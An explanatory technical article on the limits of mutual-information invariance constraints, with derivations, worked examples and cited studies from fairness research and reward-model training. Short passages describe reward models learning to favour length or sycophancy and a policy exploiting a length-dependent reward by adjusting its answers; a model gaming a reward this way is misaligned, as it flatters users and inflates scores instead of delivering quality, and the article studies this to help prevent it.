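# Can information-theoretic invariance constraints guarantee that a model ignores a feature?

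## What does it mean to constrain the information a model uses?

An invariance constraint is a condition that developers add to a machine learning model's training so that the model's output, or the internal numbers used to compute it, carries little or no information about a feature the model should ignore. The feature might be a loan applicant's sex. In language model training, it is often the length of an answer or how much the answer flatters the person who asked. "Information" here has the exact meaning defined in Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. The approach appeals to researchers because that theory includes a proof that a model cannot use information it has already discarded.

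### The problem in reward models

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer they prefer. They then fit a reward model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single score R, and train the chatbot (the "policy") to write answers that score highly. The usual way to fit the scores comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

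P(A preferred to B) = σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Training minimises the average of the loss −ln σ(R_w − R_l), where R_w is the score of the answer people preferred and R_l is the score of the other. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

This loss contains no measure of quality. Preference labels record which answer won but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, so a reward model can lower the loss by rewarding any feature that tends to accompany the winner. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives length as an example: annotators are told to choose the more informative answer, informative answers tend to be longer, and the reward model can end up favouring length for its own sake. A reward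 model can learn to favour flattery in a similar way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a single statistic of the comparison data that determines whether the fitted reward favours agreement with the user.

The effect is easy to find in practice. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions that reward models scored correctly and added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. All five models tested showed statistically significant sycophancy, though the four newer ones showed much less than the oldest. Better instructions to the judges do not reliably remove it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the language model Gemma chose between answers under a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

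The builders want R to depend on quality alone. To express this as an objective a computer can optimise, they need a measure of how much information one quantity contains about another.

### Measuring information

Let X be the input, S the feature the model should ignore, and Z the representation: the vector of numbers into which the model's encoder turns X before later stages produce an output. The entropy of S measures how uncertain S is before anyone looks at anything else:

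H(S) = −Σ P(s) ln P(s)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.693 nats, and a feature that never varies has none. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for someone who sees Z. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

Suppose S records whether an answer is longer than the median, so its two values are equally likely, and Z is a single bit that reports S correctly 90% of the time. The entropy of S is 0.693 nats before Z is observed and −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats afterwards. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.37 nats, so Z provides only a little over half of the information about S despite being correct 90% of the time.

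An equivalent definition also covers continuous quantities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a)/Q(a)]

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* define I(Z;S) as the divergence between the actual joint distribution of Z and S and the one they would have if they were independent. In the example, each of the two agreeing combinations has probability 0.45 where independence would give 0.25, and each disagreeing one has 0.05 where independence would give 0.25. The sum is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, which is again 0.37.

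I(Z;S) is therefore zero exactly when Z and S are independent, so it detects any form of dependence. Correlation can be zero even when two variables are dependent. Suppose S is −1, 0 or 1 (short, medium or long answers) with equal probability, and the score depends only on whether the answer is of medium length. Score and length then have a correlation of zero but a mutual information of 0.64 nats. Li and colleagues make this criticism of earlier reward-model methods that penalise the correlation coefficient.

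Mutual information also measures how much Z helps an adversary predict S. The adversary assigns a probability to each possible value of S, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) identifies I(Z;S) with the average reduction in this loss from seeing Z. In the example, the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.325.

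For decisions, as opposed to stated probabilities, the more natural measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P,Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

P is the distribution of Z in one group and Q is its distribution in the other. The 90% bit equals 1 with probability 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, so the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.8. Any yes-or-no decision based on Z corresponds to an event, the set of Z values that get a yes. So for any classifier that uses only Z, the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions, cannot exceed the total variation distance.

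### Why discarded information stays discarded

Suppose every later stage of a model works only from Z, perhaps adding random noise of its own, and ends in an output Ŷ. The variables S, X, Z and Ŷ then form what probabilists call a Markov chain: given any link, the later ones reveal nothing further about the earlier ones. For every such chain,

I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;S)

This is the data processing inequality. Processing can lose information about S but can never create it. The information that Z and Ŷ jointly carry about S equals both I(Z;S) + I(Ŷ;S|Z) and I(Ŷ;S) + I(Z;S|Ŷ), where the bar means "given". I(Ŷ;S|Z) is zero because Ŷ adds no information about S once Z is known, and I(Z;S|Ŷ) cannot be negative, so I(Ŷ;S) is at most I(Z;S).

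If a second stage copies the bit that matches S 90% of the time, and does so with 90% accuracy, its output matches S 82% of the time and carries 0.22 nats of information about S. No third stage can recover the 0.15 nats lost in copying, however large its network. If I(Z;S) = 0, every output computed from Z is independent of S. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) uses this step to show that any prediction made from such a representation has a demographic parity gap of zero. Li and colleagues apply the same data processing inequality to reward models, with the network's last hidden states as Z and its predicted preference as Ŷ.

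Later stages cannot use information about S that the representation lacks, as long as the representation is their only source of information about S. If a bank joins a cleaned representation to a second file listing each applicant's sex, the Markov chain assumption fails and the data processing inequality no longer applies.

Deleting S from the input achieves much less. In the United States, a ZIP code partly reveals ethnicity (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024, *10 Years of Fair Representations*), so a file that includes ZIP codes still carries information about ethnicity after the ethnicity column is removed. Length has no separate column to delete, because every text has a length.

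### Producers, consumers and the training objective

The idea of removing sensitive information from a representation once, for all later uses, comes from research on fairness. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) divided the work between an impartial party, who builds the representation, and vendors, who train classifiers on it for their own purposes. Later papers call them the data producer and the data consumers. The 2013 method assigned each person, with some probability, to one of a set of prototypes and minimised a weighted sum of three losses: the error in reconstructing the person's data, the error in predicting the target, and the difference between the two groups' average assignments to each prototype. Zemel and colleagues observed that if this last difference is small on new data, I(Z;S) is small too.

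The setting is demanding because the consumers are untrusted. A consumer may have no interest in fairness or may actively try to discriminate, and the survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that consumers with more powerful models than the producer's may recover the attribute. Reward models also have an untrusted consumer, the policy's training process, which favors whatever raises the score.

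Most methods aim at some version of one objective:

minimise L_task + λ · I(Z;S)

Here L_task measures how badly the model performs its task, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes leakage, meaning information about S that remains in Z. An encoder could minimize the penalty alone by mapping every input to the same vector, and the task loss is meant to rule out this trivial solution. In a reward model, the task loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. Li and colleagues show that lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the information that the preference carries about the prompt and the two answers, so both terms of the objective concern mutual information.

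A penalty is weaker than a strict constraint. With any finite λ, training stops when reducing leakage further would raise the task loss by more than it lowers the penalty, and some leakage may remain at that point. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) instead sets a hard limit, I(Z;S) ≤ ε, and gives up some predictive power to meet it. Both approaches require the value of I(Z;S), which depends on the full distribution of Z in each group. Developers have only samples, often of vectors with thousands of coordinates, so they optimise a substitute for I(Z;S).

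Adversarial methods train a second network to predict S from Z while training the encoder to make that prediction fail. Madras, Creager and colleagues proposed this in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) for representations that third parties will use for unknown purposes. Variational methods, which Li and colleagues use, replace the unknown probabilities with a trainable function to obtain an upper or lower bound on the mutual information. Kernel methods penalise a distance between the groups' representations rather than mutual information. This distance is usually the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between the two groups' average values for any function in a family of smooth functions.

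Finally, erasure edits the representations of a finished model rather than changing how it is trained. For reward models, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes closely related methods that estimate how strongly a reward relies on a feature such as length and then subtract that contribution.

### Theorems, certificates and audits

Researchers in this field use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength, and switching between these meanings causes a lot of confusion.

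Some guarantees are theorems about the true distribution, which generates all the data, including data nobody has collected yet. One is "If I(Z;S) = 0, every later decision is independent of S." Another is a bound that *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) takes from earlier work. Let h* be the best possible predictor of S from Z, and let BA(h*) be its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies in the two groups. Then every classifier built on Z has a demographic parity gap of at most 2·BA(h*) − 1. For the 90% bit, the bound is 0.8, which is again the total variation distance. But to use the bound, a producer has to know BA(h*), and training one particular predictor does not reveal it.

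Jovanović and colleagues define a certificate as a value T that the producer computes from a finite sample. With probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of the sample, no classifier trained on the representations has a gap above T. This must hold for any data distribution and any model the consumer chooses. They also require T to be below 1 on real data, because a gap can never exceed 1 and a procedure that always returned 1 would be valid but useless. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, define an upper confidence bound on the distance between two distributions in the same way.

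Many papers prove a theorem and then report a number that the theorem does not guarantee. Jovanović and colleagues find this pattern in several earlier methods, which prove a sound bound on unfairness in terms of the optimal adversary but compute it using a small trained network instead. If that network is weaker than the optimal adversary, the reported bound can be too low.

Such a network provides an audit. The usual procedure, as Cerrato and colleagues describe it, is to train a few classifiers, or probes, to predict S from Z and check whether they do noticeably better than guessing. If a probe succeeds, that is solid evidence of leakage. Balanced accuracy of 60% on fresh data, for example, means a total variation distance of at least 0.2, sampling error aside. But the leakage has no upper limit just because a probe fails. Hore and Barber note that, for statistical tests in general, failing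 to detect a difference between two distributions does not establish that they are similar.

An audit can miss leakage because the probe is too weak. Suppose Z consists of two bits. The first is a fair coin flip, and the second equals the first when S = 0 and differs from it when S = 1. Each bit alone is independent of S, so a probe that uses them one at a time scores 50%, while a probe that compares them predicts S perfectly. An audit can also miss leakage because the sample is too small. If the best predictor is right 52% of the time and the auditors test it on 400 cases, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the result will be hard to distinguish from guessing.

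Audits and certificates also apply only to the distribution the sample came from. This matters a great deal for reward models, because developers usually test them on a fixed collection of answers and the policy then learns to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to certify that its method had removed a bias rather than shifted it onto another feature or overcorrected for it.

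## Does zero mutual information mean the model ignores the feature?

Even if a developer solved every measurement problem and trained a reward model whose score R had exactly zero mutual information with answer length, the model could still use length to compute every score. Zero mutual information means only that nobody could learn anything about an answer's length from its score alone. Conversely, scores can correlate with length even when changing the length alone would never change them. Both cases are possible because mutual information describes how two quantities vary together across a population of inputs, while whether a model ignores a feature depends on what would happen to a single output if someone changed the feature.

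### Use without dependence

Let S be 0 or 1, and let U be a fair coin flip, independent of S, that the model can also read from its input. The model outputs S XOR U, which equals U when S = 0 and 1 − U when S = 1. The output is 1 half the time for either value of S, so its mutual information with S is zero. But if U stays fixed and S changes, the output always changes.

A reward model could behave similarly. Suppose half of all prompts are technical and half are casual, and long and short answers are equally common for both. The model gives an extra point to long answers on technical prompts and to short answers on casual ones. Across all prompts, long and short answers receive the point equally often, so the point is independent of length. But a policy sees the prompt before it writes, so it can earn the point every time by adjusting the length of its answer.

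Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions implies any bound on the probability that the output would stay the same if the feature changed. In their example, a binary feature S affects a binary output, and everything else is treated as noise. For any fixed value of the noise, the output is one of four functions of S: always 0, always 1, a copy of S, or its opposite. If the noise selects the two constant functions equally often, the output is 1 half the time for each value of S. The same is true if it selects the copy and the opposite equally often, so the data are identical in the two cases. Changing S never changes the output in the first case and always changes it in the second. Combining the two cases can give any probability of change between 0 and 1.

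Training may produce such exact cancellations, because cancelling one influence of S against another can lower the penalty. Researchers who study causation often rule them out as coincidences by assuming "faithfulness", meaning that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so. That assumption is harder to defend for a network trained to reduce dependence than for a process nobody designed.

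*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes an experiment with a similar result. The researchers generated artificial hiring records in which past decisions depended only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. The researchers then trained a classifier to equalise hiring rates for men and women without giving it the applicants' sex. It came close to equal rates by favouring long hair, and it rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience whom the old process would have hired.

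Lipton and colleagues also prove that the most accurate classifier with equal rates of positive decisions across groups sets a separate threshold for each group. So when the groups differ, the most accurate classifier that satisfies independence usually uses S.

### Dependence without use

A score that counts how many parts of a question an answer addresses doesn't change when the answer is padded with filler, but it tends to correlate with length because addressing more parts usually takes more words. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) raises this doubt about its own goal of removing the correlation with length.

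Suppose half of all answers are complete, and that 65% of complete answers but only 35% of incomplete ones are longer than the median. A score that depends only on completeness then has 0.046 nats of mutual information with length. A constraint requiring zero mutual information would forbid this score, even though changing only an answer's length would never affect its score.

A model's scores can rise with length across a dataset even though the model penalises added length. *One Bias After Another* compared correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, with padded versions of the same solutions, averaging 477. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, were less likely to prefer the correct solution over a wrong one when the correct solution was padded. Yet on a broader collection of answers,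 the scores of one of these models, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a rank correlation of 0.267 with length. Using a length penalty to bring that correlation to zero would worsen the model's bias against padded solutions. The stated target in *One Bias After Another* is therefore that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, which is narrower than neutrality towards length.

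### Three targets and the causal structures that link them

"The model ignores S" can mean at least three things. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out how these meanings relate. Here, f(X) is the model's output, and X(s) is the input as it would have been if S had been s, with all else fixed.

| Target | Condition | Name in fairness research | S XOR U | Completeness score |
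|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal independence | f(X) is independent of S | Demographic parity | Met | Not met |
| Independence given the true label | f(X) is independent of S among cases with the same Y | Equalized odds | Met | Met |
| Counterfactual invariance | f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all s and s′ | Counterfactual fairness | Not met | Met |

The last two columns assume that U is independent of S and Y together, and that the true label Y is completeness itself.

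Marginal independence and independence given Y are properties of the observed distribution, although no finite sample can establish conditional independence without further assumptions. Counterfactual invariance concerns inputs that nobody has observed. Testers approximate these inputs by editing real ones, for example by changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checking whether the predicted sentiment changes. Length is harder to change on its own, because cutting 200 words from an answer usually removes content too.

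A counterfactually invariant model can use only the part of the input that S does not affect. Whether that part is independent of S depends on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues analyse two broad cases.

In the first case, the label shapes the text. A film critic decides on a star rating Y and then writes a review X. S is the film's genre. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror, so genre and rating are associated. The part of the review that genre does not affect still reflects the rating, so it is associated with genre through the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, that association disappears. Counterfactual invariance therefore implies that the model's predictions are independent of S given Y, but they will generally not be marginally independent of S.

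In the second case, the text shapes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. Here S is the review's sentiment. Sentiment and helpfulness may share a common cause. For instance, book reviews might be more positive than others, and book buyers might also vote "helpful" more readily. Counterfactual invariance then implies marginal independence. If the association instead comes from how the dataset was selected, invariance implies independence given Y, provided that the association is purely spurious, meaning that once S and the part of the text that S doesn't affect are known, the rest of the text adds nothing to the prediction of Y.

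Human preference labels resemble the second case, because annotators read the answers before judging them. But the result also requires S to be statistically independent of the part of the input it does not affect. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a common cause can break this condition, and length in preference data is a likely example. Thorough writers produce longer and more complete answers, so length and completeness are associated even if neither affects the other. A model that uses only completeness is then counterfactually invariant to length, but its output is not marginally independent of length. Penalizing marginal dependence therefore removes useful information. Some developers of causal reward models aim for counterfactual invariance instead.

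In all these results, invariance implies independence, but the XOR example shows that independence does not by itself imply invariance. Veitch and colleagues call the independence condition necessary but not sufficient, and they tested how well enforcing it works in practice. They trained the language model BERT with a penalty on the difference between the groups' outputs, measured either overall or among cases with the same label.

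The first test used Amazon clothing reviews, where the star rating affects the text. The researchers added a meaningless suffix to "the" and "a" in some reviews so that these words carried information about S, then switched the suffixes to see whether predictions changed. With the penalty applied within labels, which matched the causal structure, 1.4% of predicted labels changed. With the marginal penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and making the penalty strong enough to improve invariance also reduced accuracy.

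The second test used unaltered reviews. The model predicted whether a product had the "Clothing" tag, and S was sentiment. The researchers then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to these swaps, so a constraint meant to make the model ignore sentiment made it use sentiment more.

### Why the two independence targets conflict

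When S and Y are associated, no model that retains information about Y can have outputs independent of S both overall and given the true label, so a developer has to choose between the two constraints. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for linear predictors.

A representation has linear guardedness for S if no linear predictor can predict S from it better than a constant guess. For a binary S, this holds exactly when the average representation is the same in both groups, so every linear score also has the same average in both groups. We call this global guardedness. Task-conditional guardedness requires the averages to match among cases that share the same Y.

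The proof takes a few lines. Let π₁ and π₀ be the probabilities that Y = 1 in the groups S = 1 and S = 0, and let β = π₁ − π₀. Under task-conditional guardedness, a linear score has some average g₁ when Y = 1 and g₀ when Y = 0, whatever the value of S. Its average in group s is therefore g₀ + π_s(g₁ − g₀), and the two groups' averages differ by

β(g₁ − g₀)

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so if β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates the two values of Y on average. By the same argument, He and colleagues prove the corresponding result for full independence.

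Suppose 65% of long answers and 35% of short ones are good, so β = 0.30. A score that averages 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, regardless of length, averages 0.65 for long answers and 0.35 for short ones. Subtracting 0.30 from every long answer's score makes these averages equal, but a good long answer then scores 0.30 less than an equally good short one. Other corrections must also leave some difference by length among answers of equal quality.

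The conflict disappears when β = 0, but satisfying the global condition still does not guarantee the conditional one. He and colleagues point out that if Y and S are independent fair coin flips and the representation is Y XOR S, the representation is independent of S, but anyone who knows both the representation and Y can work out S exactly.

They tested the theory on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as the feature to hide, and ran the photographs through four image models. They then removed the second attribute with LEACE, an erasure method that enforces global guardedness. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that an attacker scores a random photograph with that attribute higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

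On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 for every pair, as the method guarantees. On new photographs, attackers who knew the task label averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 when distinguishing people with the same label. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of this conditional leakage.

Most of that leakage was nonlinear, which LEACE is not designed to remove, so the size of these figures is weak evidence for the theorem. The results for linear attackers are more direct evidence. With representations from the image model CLIP, a linear attacker given the task label scored 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 in the most strongly associated third of pairs. The theorem predicts such leakage when the attributes are associated.

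He and colleagues also examined 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the feature to hide was a chest tube, which shows that a patient has received treatment. Tubes and pneumothorax were much more strongly associated than most CelebA pairs. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one, so β was about 0.77.

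Using representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, they compared LEACE with their own variant, which enforces guardedness separately within each diagnosis.

| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
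| Detecting a tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE reduced the linear model's accuracy far more than the task-conditional variant did, with almost no difference in conditional leakage. The loss was mainly in treated cases of pneumothorax, as the proof would suggest. The AUROC for distinguishing treated cases from images with neither condition fell from about 0.95 to about 0.61, while the AUROC for untreated cases fell from 0.89 to about 0.81. Tubes and pneumothorax usually occur together, so LEACE had to lower the scores of treated patients to equalise the average scores of patients with and without tubes.

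Part of the remaining linear leakage could have come from fitting LEACE on one sample and testing it on another. In a follow-up analysis, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same representations they released. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups, while the task-conditional variant reduced these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. The variant's advantage in accuracy depends on a strong association. Across all 85 CelebA pairs, most of them weakly associated, this advantage did not pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance.

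### What independence costs in accuracy

The conflict also limits accuracy, and *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) calculates that limit. Let a₀ and a₁ be the two groups' base rates, the fraction of each group whose true label is positive. Under marginal independence, the model gives positive decisions at the same rate q in both groups.

Within one group, the rate of positive decisions minus the base rate equals the rate of false positives minus the rate of false negatives. The size of this difference cannot exceed the sum of the two, which is the group's error rate:

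error in group 0 ≥ |a₀ − q| and error in group 1 ≥ |a₁ − q|

On the number line, the distance from a₀ to q plus the distance from q to a₁ is at least the distance from a₀ to a₁. Adding the two inequalities therefore gives

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |a₀ − a₁|

At least one group must have an error rate of half this difference or more. The bound holds for any training method and representation, so a larger network or more data cannot lower it.

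To apply this bound to preference data, suppose the longer of two answers is truly better 65% of the time and each pair is shown in random order. Let Y = 1 if the first answer is better and S = 1 if the first answer is longer. Li and colleagues also reduce length to a "longer or shorter" label for each pair. The first answer is better in 65% of the pairs where it is longer and 35% of the pairs where it is shorter. If the model's choice is independent of S, its error rates in the two groups must sum to at least 0.30.

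If the model also makes the same choice whichever answer comes first, the two error rates are equal, and each is at least 0.15. Such a model prefers the longer answer exactly half the time. Because the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs, the model has to choose the worse answer in at least 15% of all pairs. A perfect judge of quality would violate the constraint, even though it could satisfy both independence given the true label and counterfactual invariance.

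Real datasets can have stronger associations. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four language-model judges preferred the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided. If all those judgments were correct, the error rates of a length-independent model would sum to at least 0.48. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing written work, the output designed to be better was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. A judge whose choices were independent of length and unaffected by order would be wrong on at least 49.3% of those comparisons.

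### When the correlation itself is unwanted

These are drawbacks only if Y is the right standard. Sometimes the errors in Y depend on S, and a developer wants to remove the correlation between the two. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the label untrustworthy.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, describe a model that is meant to predict whether people will commit a crime, but whose training labels record only crimes that were reported and prosecuted. In the example, race affects reporting and prosecution but not offending. Under this causal structure, and assuming faithfulness, they prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant to race (counterfactual fairness) if and only if its predictions are marginally independent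 of race (demographic parity).

They also ran a small experiment on census income data with a simulated protected group and simulated labelling errors. A counterfactually fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on data without the simulated bias (82.0% against 80.3%), so an evaluation using only the biased labels would have favoured the ordinary predictor.

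The same could be true of length. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 65% of the time only because they like long answers, and the longer answer is truly better in half of all pairs. A length-independent model would still disagree with the annotators on at least 15% of pairs, but all of those disagreements could be corrections. With respect to true quality, the two base rates are equal, so the Zhao and Gordon bound is zero.

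Developers rarely know which situation they are in. *JudgmentBench* asked annotators to judge pairs again after reversing which output was longer. It concluded that even this could not separate length bias from quality, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an output to a new length may change its quality.

Independence can also be a reasonable goal when the labels are accurate but reflect an injustice. If one group had worse schools, its members may really do worse on a test, and an employer or university may still decide not to pass the disadvantage on. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls independence a "non-conservative" criterion because it often forces a change in the status quo, which is the purpose in such cases. US employment guidelines from 1978 contain a loose version of independence, under which an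 employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another.

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) consider the rule that independence is required exactly when group differences come from unjust social disparities or measurement errors. They give two counterexamples and conclude that knowing the source of the differences is not enough to decide whether to require independence.

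Privacy is another reason to want the global target. If recipients of hospital data must not learn who has had a chest tube, inferring it from the diagnosis is as much a breach as seeing the tube in the image. He and colleagues prefer the task-conditional target because they treat anything the diagnosis reveals as permitted. A hospital that did not permit that inference would need the global target and would have to accept its drawbacks.

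Even where marginal independence is the right requirement, it does not ensure that a model treats the groups equally well. As *Machine learning fairness notions* points out, an employer could select men carefully and women at random and still hire both at the same rate. Similarly, a reward model could score long answers by quality and give short ones random scores from the same distribution, and its scores would still have zero mutual information with length.

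## What does a small amount of mutual information guarantee?

Training with a penalty usually leaves some leakage, so a developer needs to know how much later decisions can depend on S when the mutual information is, for example, 0.01 nats. The data processing inequality shows that a classifier's output carries no more information about S than Z does, but *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) points out that this alone implies nothing about the demographic parity gap. Bounding the gap in terms of mutual information takes a separate argument, based on the accuracy of an adversary.

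### From a parity gap to an adversary

Suppose a classifier that reads only Z approves a fraction r₁ of the group S = 1 and a smaller fraction r₀ of the group S = 0. Anyone can use this classifier as an adversary, by guessing S = 1 for each person it approves and S = 0 for everyone else. These guesses are right for r₁ of the first group and 1 − r₀ of the second, so their balanced accuracy is

BA = ½(r₁ + 1 − r₀) = ½ + ½(r₁ − r₀)

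The parity gap r₁ − r₀ therefore equals 2·BA − 1. If r₀ is the larger rate, the adversary makes the opposite guesses and the result is the same. The best possible adversary, h*, is at least this accurate, which gives

parity gap ≤ 2·BA(h*) − 1

Madras and colleagues prove the bound this way. They also prove a version for equalized odds, in which the adversary receives the true label as well as Z.

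The right-hand side equals the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, because the approval rule with the largest gap is also the adversary with the highest balanced accuracy. A consumer who wants to discriminate can reach this bound by deciding with h*, and no consumer can exceed it.

### From nats to a parity gap

Let P and Q be the distributions of Z in the two groups. If the groups are equally common, the distribution of Z in the whole population is M = ½P + ½Q, and mutual information is the average divergence of the groups from the whole:

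I(Z;S) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result listed in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), limits the distance between any two distributions by their divergence: TV(P,Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2). Equivalently, the divergence is at least twice the squared distance. M lies halfway between P and Q, so its distance from each is ½TV(P,Q). Each of the two divergences is then at least 2 × (½TV(P,Q))² = ½TV(P,Q)², and so is their average. Hence

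TV(P,Q) ≤ √(2 I(Z;S))

| I(Z;S), nats | Parity gap at most | Best adversary's balanced accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 72% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 57% |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 52.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 50.7% |

Even a small I(Z;S) can permit a sizable gap, because the bound depends on its square root. Cutting the information a hundredfold reduces the permitted gap only tenfold, and a developer who wants to guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 needs I(Z;S) to be no more than 0.00005 nats. At 0.01 nats, an employer could still hire 50% of men and 36% of women, a ratio of 0.72, which is below the four-fifths threshold in the US employment guidelines.

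No better proof could remove the square root. *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that the constant in Pinsker's inequality is optimal, so for small distances the least possible divergence grows with the square of the distance. Simple leaks come very close to this limit. For example, a bit that matches S 57% of the time has a gap of 0.14 and carries 0.0098 nats.

### Groups of unequal size

Gupta and colleagues proved a bound for groups of any size. If π is the share of the population with S = 1 and Δ is the parity gap of any classifier that reads only Z, then

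I(Z;S) ≥ (1 − π) f(πΔ) + π f((1 − π)Δ)

f(V) = max[ ln((2 + V)/(2 − V)) − 2V/(2 + V), V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288 ]

The function f is a refinement of Pinsker's inequality. The shares enter because a large group lies close to the population as a whole and a small group lies further away. For small gaps only the term V²/2 matters, and the bound is approximately

Δ ≤ √(2 I(Z;S) / (π(1 − π)))

For equal groups this is √(8I), twice the limit derived above. The proof limits the gap by the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q, which is twice the total variation distance. Using total variation itself, with Pinsker's inequality, gives a limit half as large:

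Δ ≤ √(I(Z;S) / (2π(1 − π)))

At 0.01 nats, this sharper limit is 0.14 for equal groups but 0.32 when one group makes up 5% of the population. Membership of a rare group has little entropy, so a few hundredths of a nat can reveal a lot about it. If 1% of people have S = 1, a representation that identifies every one of them carries only 0.056 nats of information about S. If the groups were equal, 0.056 nats would limit the gap to 0.33.

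For more than two groups, Gupta and colleagues prove that I(Z;S) ≥ f(αΔ), where α is the share of the smallest group and Δ is the largest gap between any two groups. With ten equally common groups and 0.01 nats of mutual information, the resulting limit on Δ is above 1, which Δ cannot exceed anyway.

Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, built a training method on the two-group theorem. The user chooses a maximum gap, and the method returns a representation only if a statistical test indicates that its mutual information is low enough to keep the gap within that maximum. In a follow-up, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Adult, a set of US census records. Keeping the gap below 0.2 required mutual information of at most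 0.0044 nats. The representations that passed had gaps near zero, far below the allowed maximum, and predictions made from them were relatively poor.

The follow-up paper called the constraint overly conservative and replaced it with a separately trained adversary. The new guarantee assumes that this adversary is optimal, which training it cannot confirm. Some of the conservatism was avoidable, since the sharper limit would have allowed about 0.018 nats. The original method also tested an upper bound on I(Z;S) that includes what Z reveals about the rest of the input, so it penalised useful information too.

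Luo and colleagues' second reason for calling the theorem too strict comes from Gupta and colleagues' experiments on Adult, where a representation with about 0.035 nats of mutual information had an observed gap of about 0.15. Luo and colleagues infer that 0.035 nats is low enough to ensure a gap of at most 0.15. One representation can't establish this, because another with the same mutual information could allow a gap of about 0.28.

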